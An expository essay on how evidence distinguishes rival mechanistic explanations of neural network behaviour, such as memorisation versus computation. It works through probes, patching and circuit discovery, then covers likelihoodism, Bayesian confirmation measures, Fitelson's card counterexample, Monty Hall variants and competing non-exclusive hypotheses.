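# Contrastive Evidence Between Rival Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Network Behaviour

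## Mechanistic explanations and the evidence that compares them

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers often find that two or more algorithms could explain the same behaviour. They then need evidence that distinguishes between them, and they can easily misjudge which evidence does so.

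Suppose researchers train a network solely to add two digits, using 80 of the 100 ordered pairs and holding back the other 20. The training set includes 3 + 4, and the network outputs 7 when given that pair. It may have stored the answer and now retrieve it, or it may compute the sum by steps that would work equally well for a pair outside the training set. We would expect the answer 7 either way.

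Memorisation here means producing an output from information stored about that particular training example. Generalisation means producing it by a computation that also gives correct answers on examples outside the training set. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of code-writing models, notes several other definitions of memorisation, a prominent one being the exact reproduction of training data. By that definition, the adder has memorised "3 + 4 = 7" even if it computes the sum afresh each time. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) objects to this definition because a language model can add two numbers correctly without ever having seen the equation. It measures memorisation in bits instead. A model holds information about an example to the extent that someone with access to the model could write the example in a shorter code. Only the saving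 beyond what a reference model of the general pattern already gives counts as "unintended memorization". For example, if a training item states the 31 digits of 2^100, the ability to do arithmetic accounts for some of the information in that item, and that part does not count as unintended memorisation.

A single network can also both store answers and compute them from a rule. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, point out that a rule for addition is preferable to a stored list of every sum, whereas the capital of France probably has to be stored. In their mathematical model, a rule determines most of the training labels and the rest are random. They measure how well the same learner recalls the random labels and how accurately it labels new inputs that follow the rule, and they work out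 when it can do well on both.

### What a mechanistic explanation claims

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The result, called the unit's activation, feeds the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The smallest network that can add two numbers has two inputs, one output unit, both weights equal to 1 and no non-linear function. Given 3 and 4, it computes 1 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 7. Anyone can tell from the two weights that this network adds, but nobody can work out what a network computes by reading thousands of weights, let alone billions.

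Most language models are transformers, which arrange the same components in a more complex way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as containing attention heads, which mainly move information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary units, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers read from.

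A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which algorithm a network runs to produce a behaviour and where in the network it runs. "It computes the sum" is therefore only half an explanation of the digit adder. A full explanation might add that certain units in the first layer represent each digit as a quantity, a group in the second layer adds the quantities, and the output layer turns the total into an answer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka take the idea from the philosophers of science Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds the requirement that such explanations be falsifiable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field still has no shared formal definition of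 a "mechanistic description".

Some researchers develop such explanations by isolating the components that matter and then working out what each one does. Others work top-down, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, and begin with a list of algorithms that the model might implement. A clear advantage of starting with a list is that researchers know the rival explanations before they choose an experiment.

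### What each kind of evidence observes

The easiest evidence to collect is accuracy on unseen examples, which requires only the model's outputs. If the adder gets the 20 held-back pairs right, a plain table of the 80 training answers cannot easily explain that. But Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs may run radically different computations, and that test questions often leak into the training data, in which case they are not unseen. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) still calls the usual split between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. The adder supports this view, since its score on the held-back pairs is direct evidence about which algorithm it runs, though not about where in the network it runs.

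Researchers can also design prompts on which rival mechanisms produce different outputs. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes addition prompts such as 21 + 285 + 91 + 497 whose training target is an arbitrary string instead of the sum. The output then shows whether the model recalled the string from memory or added the numbers to get 894.

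A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe on the adder's second layer recovers the total with high accuracy, the total is decodable there, but the network may not have computed it. The activations may carry the two digits separately, and the probe itself may add them. For example, a linear probe on the raw inputs 3 and 4, with both weights equal to 1, would output 7 before the network had done any work. Barez and colleagues describe a partial safeguard: train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. The random-label accuracy shows how much of the probe's success comes from its own capacity to fit patterns. Even when a probe's result is sound, later layers may not use the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang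 and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required.

The logit lens is similar to a probe but needs no training. It treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. If h is the vector of activations at that layer and W is the matrix that normally converts final activations into a score for each possible output, the lens computes Wh and shows which outputs score highest. On an adder that counted up from 4, it might show 5, 6 and 7 in successive layers. It might also show nonsense, because intermediate layers need not keep information in the format that W requires. Like a probe, the lens gives correlational evidence, and the network may never use the information it displays.

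Interventions test what the network uses. In an ablation, researchers remove a part of the network, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measure how the output changes. In patching, they replace the part's activations with those from another run. The effect size is the score on the normal run minus the score on the altered run. With the adder, researchers could record the activations of a group of units on 3 + 5 and insert them into a run on 3 + 4. If the output changes from 7 to 8, those units causally affect the output.

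This effect does not show that the network adds. If 3 + 5 was in the training set, the pasted activity could instead have switched a lookup from the entry for 3 + 4 to the entry for 3 + 5. This illustrates Hu and colleagues' distinction between causal relevance and causal role, since the same effect can fit different accounts of what a component does. Small effects can also mislead. After researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so a small effect may reflect this compensation more than the heads being unused. Hu and colleagues also note that patching results can depend on how the experimenter corrupts the input and which score they use.

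Circuit extraction uses interventions to find a circuit, a set of components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. One procedure, automatic circuit discovery, works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time and deletes each connection whose patch changes the score by less than a chosen threshold. Researchers then test whether the remaining circuit is necessary, meaning that removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it receives activations from a corrupted run. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. Extraction locates the computation, but it would return a circuit whether the adder used a lookup table or an adding procedure, so finding a circuit does not by itself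 show which one the network uses.

### Favouring relates evidence to two explanations

When choosing between rival explanations, it is more useful to ask whether a result favours one over the other than whether it supports either one alone. Favouring relates three things: the evidence and the two hypotheses. *Favoring, Likelihoodism, and Bayesianism*, a short philosophical note, adds that background evidence is, strictly, a fourth.

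The relevant quantities are likelihoods, which Hawthorne's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* describes as hypothesis-based probabilities of evidence claims. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, not the probability of the hypothesis. By the law of likelihood, evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes that evidence more probable.

The adder gives easy numbers. If it reliably computes sums, the probability that it answers 7 to 3 + 4 is about 1. If it retrieves stored answers reliably, the probability is also about 1, so the answer favours neither. Now take a held-back pair, 6 + 2. Computation again gives the answer 8 a probability of about 1. A bare lookup table has no entry, and if the network then guesses evenly among the 19 possible sums from 0 to 18, the probability is 1/19, or about 5%. The answer 8 favours computation over the bare table. Twenty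 correct answers on the 20 held-back pairs do so overwhelmingly, since independent guesses would achieve that less than once in 10^25 attempts. (The even guessing is an assumption. A table that fell back on a similar pair would guess better.)

The same observation can favour a hypothesis over one rival but not over another. If the alternative is a table that ignores order, and 2 + 6 was in the training set, the table also yields 8 for 6 + 2. That answer, which was strong evidence against the previous rival, now favours neither hypothesis. To test computation against this table, researchers would have to hold back a pair in both orders. If the alternative is instead a different way of computing, such as counting up from the larger digit one step at a time, no number of correct answers on unseen pairs can distinguish the two hypotheses, and researchers must look for the intermediate totals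 inside the network.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that testing a theory against an alternative requires an observation to which the two assign different probabilities, given the same auxiliary assumptions. Testing the theory against a different alternative may require a different observation. We therefore cannot say whether an experiment tests the addition hypothesis until we know the competing hypothesis. Defeating one competitor also does not settle which of the others to believe. *Contrastive Discovery*, a paper on automated science, makes this criticism of methods that evaluate one hypothesis at a time, and proposes scoring evidence by how it shifts belief across a set of competing explanations.

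Hu and colleagues describe an experiment that compares rival explanations of neural activity in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor region carry activity that predicts the movement. One half might sustain this activity alone, both might hold it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern was disrupted but quickly recovered, which is hard to explain if each half maintains its activity without input from the other. That result alone does not show where the recovery came from. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended, which suggested that the intact half had driven the recovery in the first case. Both interventions were needed to support the explanation that the halves are coupled and partly redundant.

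"Contrastive explanation", the study of why a network gave this output rather than that one, is a different subject despite the similar name.

### Two directions of entailment

One statement entails another when the second must be true if the first is. An explanation can entail an observation or be entailed by it, and people easily confuse the two.

An explanation entails an observation when it predicts that observation with certainty. For example, "The network correctly computes the sum of any two digits" entails that the network will answer 7 to 3 + 4. In what philosophers call the hypothetico-deductive account, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis, together with suitable background assumptions, entails that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) sums this up as "deduction-in-reverse". This makes it hard to compare explanations when a rival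 entails the same observation, as it may. "The network has stored the correct answer to every training pair and always retrieves it" also entails the answer 7.

An observation entails an explanation when nothing else could have produced it. This gives the explanation much stronger support, and does not require the explanation to predict the observation. In the encyclopedia's example, seeing a black swan proves conclusively that black swans exist, but the hypothesis that black swans exist does not entail that this particular bird is one. The basic hypothetico-deductive account therefore treats the sighting as neutral, which is absurd.

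The two-weight network described earlier is a mechanistic example. Given its layout, if both weights equal 1, it must add its inputs. But a network that adds its inputs need not have those weights. With one more layer, two weights of 2 followed by a weight of ½ would give the same sums. So a researcher who has shown only that an explanation predicts a result still has to ask what other explanations would have predicted it.

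## When evidence entails one of the explanations

Researchers can apply the law of likelihood without knowing whether the evidence entails one of the explanations. In some cases where the evidence does entail one, the law seems to favour the wrong explanation.

P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true. The full law is that E favours H1 over H2 if and only if P(E|H1) is greater than P(E|H2), and that the ratio P(E|H1)/P(E|H2) measures how strongly. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, credits this formulation to the philosopher Ian Hacking. Likelihoodists base their whole account of evidence on the law. Bayesians, their main opponents here, also give each hypothesis a prior, which is its probability before the evidence comes in, and ask how the evidence changes that probability.

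### A spade, an ace and a black card

In 2007 the philosopher Branden Fitelson published a counterexample to the law. Someone draws a card from a shuffled deck of 52 and tells you it is a spade. Does this favour the hypothesis that the card is the ace of spades, or the hypothesis that it is black?

If the card is the ace of spades, the probability that it is a spade is 1. If the card is black, the probability is 13/26, or 1/2. By the law, the evidence therefore favours "ace of spades" over "black" by a factor of 2. But every spade is black, and twelve of the thirteen spades are not the ace. As Titelbaum says, most of us think the evidence obviously favours "black".

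Fitelson proposed a principle that gives this answer. If E is conclusive evidence for one hypothesis but only inconclusive evidence for another, E favours the first. The principle is based on the idea that no evidential support can be stronger than entailment.

Pruss (2011), in *Conclusive evidence and confirmation*, rejects the principle. Suppose you see someone shoot Jones, and you then walk over and find Jones dead. You have conclusive evidence that Jones is dead, but slightly less than conclusive evidence that Jones was killed, since Jones might have died of something else at the same moment. By Fitelson's principle the evidence favours "dead" over "killed", which Pruss thinks is wrong. Pruss accepts that the evidence confirms "dead" more than it confirms "killed", and denies only that it confirms "dead" *over* "killed". In both examples one hypothesis is a special case of the other: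 anyone killed is dead, and the ace of spades is black. The meaning of "over" is not very clear between two such hypotheses, which may be why our intuitions about the two examples conflict.

### How much the evidence raises each probability

Bayesians can avoid the word "over" by asking how much the evidence raises the probability of each hypothesis and then comparing the two increases. The result depends on how they measure an increase. Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, compares several measures, including the three below. (Steel takes logarithms of two of them, which does not affect the ranking.)

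- The difference measure is P(H|E) − P(H), the probability of H after the evidence minus its prior.
- The ratio measure is P(H|E)/P(H).
- The likelihood-ratio measure is P(E|H)/P(E|not-H).

Before the draw, "ace of spades" has probability 1/52 and "black" has probability 1/2. Once we know the card is a spade, the probabilities become 1/13 and 1.

| Measure | Ace of spades | Black | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
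| Difference | 1/13 − 1/52 ≈ 0.06 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | Black |
| Ratio | (1/13)/(1/52) = 4 | 1/(1/2) = 2 | Ace of spades |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/(12/51) = 4.25 | (1/2)/0, infinite | Black |

The ratio measure always ranks hypotheses as the law does. By Bayes' theorem, P(H|E)/P(H) equals P(E|H)/P(E), and P(E) is the same for every hypothesis, so the ranking depends only on the likelihoods. Steel points out that it is the only one of the three measures on which equal likelihoods always mean equal confirmation.

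The name "likelihood-ratio measure" is confusing because the law also uses a ratio of likelihoods. The law compares H1 with H2, whereas the measure compares each hypothesis with its catch-all, the hypothesis that it is false. If E entails H, E cannot occur when H is false, so P(E|not-H) is zero. The table shows zero for the catch-all of "black", which is "red", because no red card is a spade. The catch-all of "ace of spades" covers the other 51 cards, 12 of which are spades. The measure can therefore be used to detect entailment, but the law cannot, because it does not use catch-alls.

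Catch-alls are hard to work with outside card games. In Titelbaum's example, we know only that general relativity is false, so it is unclear what to expect from an experiment. "The network does not compute the sum" has the same problem, since it covers every kind of lookup table and much else.

Under a more cautious principle, the weak law of likelihood, E favours H1 over H2 if P(E|H1) is greater than P(E|H2) and P(E|not-H1) is no greater than P(E|not-H2). In the card case, "ace of spades" has the higher likelihood, but so does its catch-all (12/51 against 0), so the weak law does not apply. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* uses "weak law" differently, for the qualitative half of the ordinary law.

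All three measures in the table satisfy the weak law, but *Unfolding the grammar of Bayesian confirmation* (Festa and Cevolani, 2017) shows that some others do not. One measure it mentions is the difference multiplied by the prior, P(H) × [P(H|E) − P(H)]. Suppose E has probability 0.5 and raises one hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.36 and another from 0.5 to 0.6. The likelihoods are then 0.9 and 0.6, and E has probability 0.4 under both catch-alls, so by the weak law E favours the first hypothesis. But the measure ranks the second higher, at 0.05 against 0.032.

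### Entailment between exclusive hypotheses

These disputes disappear if the evidence E entails one hypothesis, H1, and H1 excludes the other, H2. We assume that E and both hypotheses start with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Whenever E is true, H1 is true and H2 is therefore false, so P(E|H2) = 0 and observing E refutes H2.

E favours H1 over H2 on each account. E occurs only when H1 is true, so P(E|H1) = P(E)/P(H1), which is above zero, while P(E|H2) = 0. The law of likelihood therefore favours H1. The difference measure is positive for H1, at 1 − P(H1), and negative for H2, at −P(H2). The ratio measure is 1/P(H1) for H1, which is above 1, and 0 for H2. The likelihood-ratio measure is infinite for H1 and 0 for H2. The weak law also applies, because P(E|not-H1) = 0, and Fitelson's principle applies because E is conclusive for H1 and rules out H2. In the card example, E is that the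 card is a spade, H1 is that it is black, and H2 is that it is red.

The proof also shows that every counterexample like Fitelson's requires H1 and H2 to be compatible. If E entails H1 but does not favour it over H2 according to the law, then P(E|H2) must be above zero, which means that H1 and H2 can both be true.

Some likelihoodists therefore apply the law only to hypotheses that exclude each other. Titelbaum counts Jake Chandler among them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* also states the law only for incompatible pairs. This version avoids a wrong result for "ace of spades" against "black" because it doesn't apply to that pair. It also doesn't apply to many pairs of explanations of neural networks, since both can often be true.

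### Exclusive hypotheses without entailment

Two explanations can exclude each other without that settling the dispute between them. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and opens one of the other two doors, never the one with the car. If the car is behind door 1, the host chooses between doors 2 and 3 at random. Suppose the host opens door 3. "The car is behind door 1" and "the car is behind door 2" exclude each other, but the evidence entails neither.

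The host opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, and has to open it if the car is behind door 2. The evidence therefore favours door 2 by a factor of 2 under the law. The Bayesian measures agree when the three doors start out equally probable, because door 1 stays at 1/3 while door 2 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The weak law also favours door 2, because the catch-all for door 2 has a likelihood of 1/4 and the catch-all for door 1 has a likelihood of 1/2.

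Now suppose the producers prefer certain doors. In 100 shows where the contestant picks door 1, the car is behind door 1 in 50, door 2 in 5 and door 3 in 45. The host opens door 3 in about 25 of the shows where the car is behind door 1 and in all 5 where it is behind door 2. So when the host opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 rises from 50% to 83% (25 of 30), and the probability that it is behind door 2 rises from 5% to 17% (5 of 30).

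The probability of door 1 rises by 33 percentage points and that of door 2 by only 12, so the difference measure now favours door 1, as does the likelihood-ratio measure. The host opens door 3 in 50% of the shows with the car behind door 1 and in 10% of all the others, a ratio of 5. For door 2, the figures are 100% and 26%, a ratio of 3.8. The ratio measure still favours door 2, because its probability has more than tripled, and the law of likelihood still favours door 2 as well.

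Both doors gained probability because door 3 lost its 45%. If we set door 3 aside from the start, door 1 has 91% of what remains (50 of 55 shows), and the evidence lowers this to 83%. In general, the odds of H1 against H2 after the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by P(E|H1)/P(E|H2). So for exclusive hypotheses, the law says that evidence favours H1 over H2 exactly when it raises the probability of H1 given that one of the two is true. Titelbaum reports that Chandler defends the law in these terms.

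This seems to be the right question when comparing two explanations of a network. If an experiment rules out a popular third explanation, the other two both become more probable, and the one with the higher prior may gain more percentage points simply because it started higher. It would be odd to cite that gain as evidence for it over the other.

Titelbaum disagrees, and gives an example from the card game Hearts. Another player passes you a card, and an onlooker sees only that it is a heart. The two of hearts would mildly annoy you. Any of the other twelve hearts, or the queen of spades, would make you angry. The likelihoods are 1 for annoyance and 12/13 for anger, so the law favours annoyance. Titelbaum thinks seeing a heart favours anger, and 72% of respondents to a small online poll agreed.

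Chandler replies by first assuming that the card is one of the fourteen that would provoke anger or annoyance. The glimpse then rules out only the queen of spades, and lowers the probability of anger from 13/14 to 12/13. Steven van Enk objects that this assumption is not neutral between the hypotheses. It raises the probability of anger from 25% to 93%, and that of annoyance only from 2% to 7%, but it multiplies both by the same factor, 52/14. Whether it is neutral therefore depends on whether we compare differences or ratios, which is what the two sides were already arguing about.

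The accounts above can disagree in these ways only when there is a third possibility besides H1 and H2. If H1 and H2 exclude each other and one of them must be true, each is the other's catch-all. Evidence that is more probable under H1 than under H2 then raises the probability of H1 and lowers that of H2, so it favours H1 on every account. Researchers can sometimes arrange this by testing a claim against its denial, for example "the output depends on these units" against "the output does not depend on these units".

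### Why likelihoodists leave out priors

The statistician Richard Royall, whose 1997 book is a standard defence of likelihoodism, objects to making evidence depend on priors at all. In the two versions of Monty Hall, the host followed the same rule and opened the same door, but the difference measure switched from favouring door 2 to favouring door 1 because we changed the priors. In science, priors often vary from one researcher to the next, so two people could agree on everything about an experiment and still disagree about which hypothesis its result favours.

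Royall separates how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another from what we should believe. Suppose you draw the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. By the law of likelihood, this favours "all 52 cards are aces of diamonds" over "this is an ordinary deck" by a factor of 52. But you may well have started out thousands of times more confident that the deck was ordinary, in which case you should still believe it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likelihoodists want scientists to publish the likelihoods and let readers combine them with their own priors if they wish.

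There are two difficulties with this. First, *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* observes that researchers do not always agree on likelihoods, and that they sometimes do agree on priors, when these reflect historical data. The record of 100 shows would be such a case. Second, strict likelihoodists reject likelihoods for composite hypotheses, which combine several precise ones. "Black" covers 26 cards, and its likelihood of 1/2 is an average that depends on how probable each card is. We know those probabilities for a shuffled deck, but nobody knows them for all the possible adding procedures covered by "the network computes the sum somehow".

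Elliott Sober, another defender of the law, accepts that it goes wrong in the card case. He thinks Bayesian methods should decide whenever data or a well-tested theory can justify the priors, as they can for a shuffled deck, and he restricts the law to cases where neither can. Arthur Eddington, for instance, could work out how probable his eclipse observations were under Einstein's theory and under Newton's, but not how probable either theory was.

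Titelbaum replies with a deck that is missing a few unknown cards but still contains the ace of spades. Nobody can now justify exact priors, so Sober would have to use the law, but a spade still seems to favour "black" over "ace of spades". Titelbaum also asks why we should trust the law in cases where we cannot check it if it fails in cases where we can. I-don't-know priors therefore do not seem to have caused the problem. Chandler's restriction to exclusive hypotheses handles both decks and leaves only cases like Hearts, where intuitions are less firm.

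Likelihoodists might try to settle the matter by proving the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a consequence of Bayes' theorem, because evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio. Steel objects to a closely related argument on the grounds that Bayes' theorem concerns only probabilities, not degrees of confirmation. Drawing a conclusion about confirmation from the theorem requires assuming that only changes in the odds matter, which someone who prefers the difference measure will not accept. Steel concludes that no single measure is best for every purpose. Chandler (2013), in *Contrastive Confirmation*, compares four probabilistic accounts of favouring and prefers the law to the other three.

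### When the entailment needs an assumption

A researcher can avoid most of this argument by finding evidence that entails an explanation, but experiments on real networks rarely provide it without auxiliary assumptions. In the patching experiment on the digit adder, activations from 3 + 5 made the network answer 3 + 4 with 8 instead of 7. Let E be this result, H1 the claim that the output depends on the patched units, and H2 the claim that it does not. E entails H1 only when combined with an auxiliary assumption, K, that the intervention did not disturb anything else. If we don't assume K, we can't rule out that a bug in the code overwrote other units too and that those changed the output.

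This is still enough to limit how probable E can be under H2. Since E and K entail H1, and H1 excludes H2, the three statements E, K and H2 cannot all be true. If H2 is true, E can occur only when K is false. Therefore

P(E|H2) = P(E and not-K|H2) ≤ P(not-K|H2).

Suppose that P(E|H1) = 0.8 and P(not-K|H2) = 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then at least 0.8/0.05 = 16.

The 0.05 has to be the probability of a disturbance *if H2 is true*, which may be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose 5% of such interventions disturb something and H2 has a prior of 10%. If all the disturbances happen in cases where H2 is true, P(not-K|H2) is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and the guaranteed ratio is only 1.6.

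The bound can also be too pessimistic, because a botched intervention need not produce the predicted result. If a disturbed network outputs one of the 19 possible sums at random, it outputs 8 one time in 19. P(E|H2) is then about 0.0026, and the ratio is about 300. This is a good reason to predict a particular new output rather than "some change".

Repeating the experiment with the same code does little to rule out a bug, which would probably show up every time. A different experiment with independent errors helps much more. If it has the same two probabilities, the combined ratio is at least 16 × 16 = 256.

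Auxiliary assumptions can also weaken evidence that looks overwhelming, such as the adder's perfect score on the 20 held-back pairs. If there is a 5% chance that all 20 leaked into the training set, a bare lookup table has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, and the ratio in favour of computation drops from more than 10^25 to about 20. Testing more pairs from the same source would hardly raise the ratio, but checking the training data might.

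Even with a likelihood ratio of 16, how strongly we should believe H1 depends on its prior odds. Odds of 1 to 1 become a probability of 94%, but odds of 1 to 100 become a probability of only 14%. *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* argues that there is no good way to get from likelihoods to beliefs or decisions without priors. This is a problem for likelihoodism as a complete method, but not for the bound, which anyone can combine with a prior.

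### Crucial experiments and unconceived alternatives

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem denied that physics has crucial experiments, which would establish one theory by refuting its rival. He discussed Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and water. Newton's particle theory implied that light is faster in water, and the wave theory implied that it is slower. Foucault found that it is slower. Duhem argued that this result refuted only the combination of the particle theory and the other assumptions behind its prediction, so a defender of the theory could give up one of those assumptions instead. Refuting the particle theory would not prove the wave theory either, since light might be something that nobody had yet imagined.

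The bound partly answers Duhem's point about assumptions. Researchers do not have to be certain of K. Anyone who defends H2 by arguing that K failed has to maintain that K was reasonably likely to fail, and researchers can test that separately. They could copy activations from one run on 3 + 4 into another run on 3 + 4, which should change nothing. They could also patch other groups of units and see how often the output changes to 8 anyway.

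Duhem's point about unimagined theories is harder to answer. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has developed it into the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. His examples include nineteenth-century theories of heredity, Darwin's among them. If this has happened so often, we should expect it to be happening now, including in the mechanistic explanation of neural networks, which is a young subject.

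One reply is that we can say evidence favours one explanation over another without listing every possible explanation. If the evidence favours computation over a bare table, it still does so after someone thinks of a third explanation. This is correct, but it supports only the comparison, not the claim that the favoured explanation is true.

Entailment allows a stronger reply. The derivation of the bound used nothing about H2 except that H1 excludes it, so we can put the catch-all in its place:

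P(E|not-H1) ≤ P(not-K|not-H1).

This bound covers every alternative to H1, including those nobody has conceived, but it works only if E and K entail H1. If researchers say "entails" when they mean that they cannot think of another way to get the result, an unconceived alternative may still produce it. The bound is safer for modest claims, such as that the output depends on certain units, than for claims about which algorithm the network runs.

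Without entailment, researchers can try to approximate the catch-all. Fitelson and Thomason consider listing the alternatives to a theory from most to least probable, and stopping when the unlisted ones make up less than a small fraction of the catch-all's total probability. They assume finitely many alternatives, all incompatible with the theory. Even a small remainder can greatly change the result. Suppose bare tables make up 99% of the probability of the alternatives to computation in the digit adder. The other 1% belongs to a table that ignores order, and the training set happens to contain the reverse of every held-back pair. The order-ignoring table is certain to get all 20 sums right, so the catch-all gives a perfect score a probability of about 0.01. The ratio in favour of computation is then about 100, not 10^25. Researchers can design a test against this table only if they have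 thought of it.

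## When two explanations of a network exclude each other

A network that has stored an answer may also be able to compute it, so proof that it stored the answer need not refute the claim that it computes the answer. Researchers still treat the two explanations as rivals, which can be reasonable because one explanation can make another less necessary without ruling it out.

### Competition between explanations that can both be true

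In *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, Schupbach and Glass (2017) say that two hypotheses compete, given some evidence E, if learning that one is true would make the other less probable. Mutually exclusive hypotheses are the extreme case, where the other's probability drops to zero. Competition comes in degrees, and most of it is weaker than this.

Hypotheses can compete directly, before anyone has looked at the evidence. For example, a detective may doubt that Smith and Jones committed a robbery together because they are sworn enemies, although they could have. Hypotheses can also compete indirectly, when either would explain the same evidence.

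The extinction of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago is an example of indirect competition. The leading hypothesis is an asteroid impact, and another is massive volcanic activity in the Deccan region of India. An impact does not make eruptions less likely, so the hypotheses do not compete directly. But the extinction is evidence for both, and once we accept that an asteroid struck, we need eruptions less to explain the extinction. Schupbach and Glass recount that one group of scientists argued against volcanism in 2010 essentially on these grounds. Critics replied that the evidence as a whole is much more probable given both events than given the impact alone. If they are right, the hypotheses may not compete at all. Other researchers have since argued that the impact sped up the eruptions, in which case each hypothesis directly supports the other.

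There is a simple test for hypotheses that are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the probability of the other before the evidence comes in. They compete over E if and only if

P(E|both) × P(E|neither) < P(E|only the first) × P(E|only the second).

We can see why by rearranging it:

P(E|both) / P(E|only the second) < P(E|only the first) / P(E|neither).

The left side is the factor by which the first hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence E if the second is true, and the right side is the same factor if the second is false. When the left side is smaller, E is weaker evidence for the first hypothesis if the second is true, so learning that the second is true removes some of the support that E gave to the first.

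### A worked example: stored, computed or both

Suppose a language model correctly answers a multiple-choice maths question with four options. Let M be the hypothesis that the model has stored the answer and G the hypothesis that it can compute the answer. We assume M and G are independent and each has probability 0.5. The model answers correctly with probability 0.95 if both are true, 0.9 if only one is true, and 0.25 if neither is true and it has to guess.

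M and G compete over the correct answer, because 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.24 is less than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The four combinations of M and G each have a prior probability of 0.25, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.25 × (0.95 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.25) = 0.75. The combinations that include G contribute 0.25 × (0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 0.46 of this. A correct answer therefore raises the probability of G from 0.5 to 0.46/0.75 ≈ 0.62, and the probability of M rises equally.

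If we then learn that M is true, G falls back to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.9), or about 0.51. The stored answer would probably have produced the right output anyway, so the output now tells us almost nothing about whether the model can compute. (If M and G each gave a correct answer less than about 49% of the time on their own, and still 95% of the time together, the inequality would reverse and learning M would make G more probable.)

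Now suppose the model reproduces an arbitrary identifier, say "QK-4471", from the published reference answer. Nobody could work out the identifier from the question. Suppose the model reproduces it with probability 0.5 if it has stored the answer and 0 otherwise. The observation then entails M. Its probability given G is 0.25, because only half of the models that can compute the answer have also stored it. By the law of likelihood, the observation favours M over G by 2 to 1.

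But G stays at exactly 0.5. The identifier appears equally often in models that can compute and models that cannot.

| | At the start | After the correct answer | After the identifier | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and can compute | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Stored only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Can compute only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for G** | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

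The identifier refutes only the hypothesis that the model can compute the answer *and has not stored it*. Although it proves M and the law favours M over G, a researcher would be mistaken to report it as evidence that the model cannot do the maths.

The last column is analogous to the dinosaur case. A layer of clay from the time of the extinction is rich in iridium, an element rare on Earth but common in meteorites. The iridium is evidence for the impact, and it bears on the eruptions only because there is also an extinction to explain. Similarly, if we have already counted the correct answer in G's favour, the identifier lowers G's probability from 0.62 to 0.51, but not below its starting value.

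All of this depends on M and G being independent. Suppose instead that storing answers uses up capacity that a model needs for computing, so that G has probability 0.3 if M is true and 0.7 if M is false. The identifier then lowers the probability of G from 0.5 to 0.3. If the larger models are better at both storing and computing, these probabilities might be reversed, and the identifier would raise the probability of G to 0.7. So anyone who treats signs of memorisation as evidence against the ability to compute needs evidence about how the two are correlated in models of that kind.

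### What goes wrong if we assume exclusivity

Treating M and G as exclusive, even as a simplification, would be a serious error in the example. After the correct answer, "stored and can compute" is the most probable of the four combinations, but the simplification gives it a probability of zero. The identifier would then appear to refute G.

Schupbach and Glass used computer simulations to measure how much harm the assumption does in general. They generated ten million random cases for each degree of direct competition. In every case, the evidence was more probable if one hypothesis was true than if neither was, and more probable still if both were. They then checked how often a reasoner who wrongly assumed the hypotheses were exclusive would pick the hypothesis that was actually more probable.

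When direct competition was strong, with each hypothesis on average at least three times as probable when the other was false as when it was true, the reasoner chose correctly more than 97% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70% as the hypotheses came close to entailing each other. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

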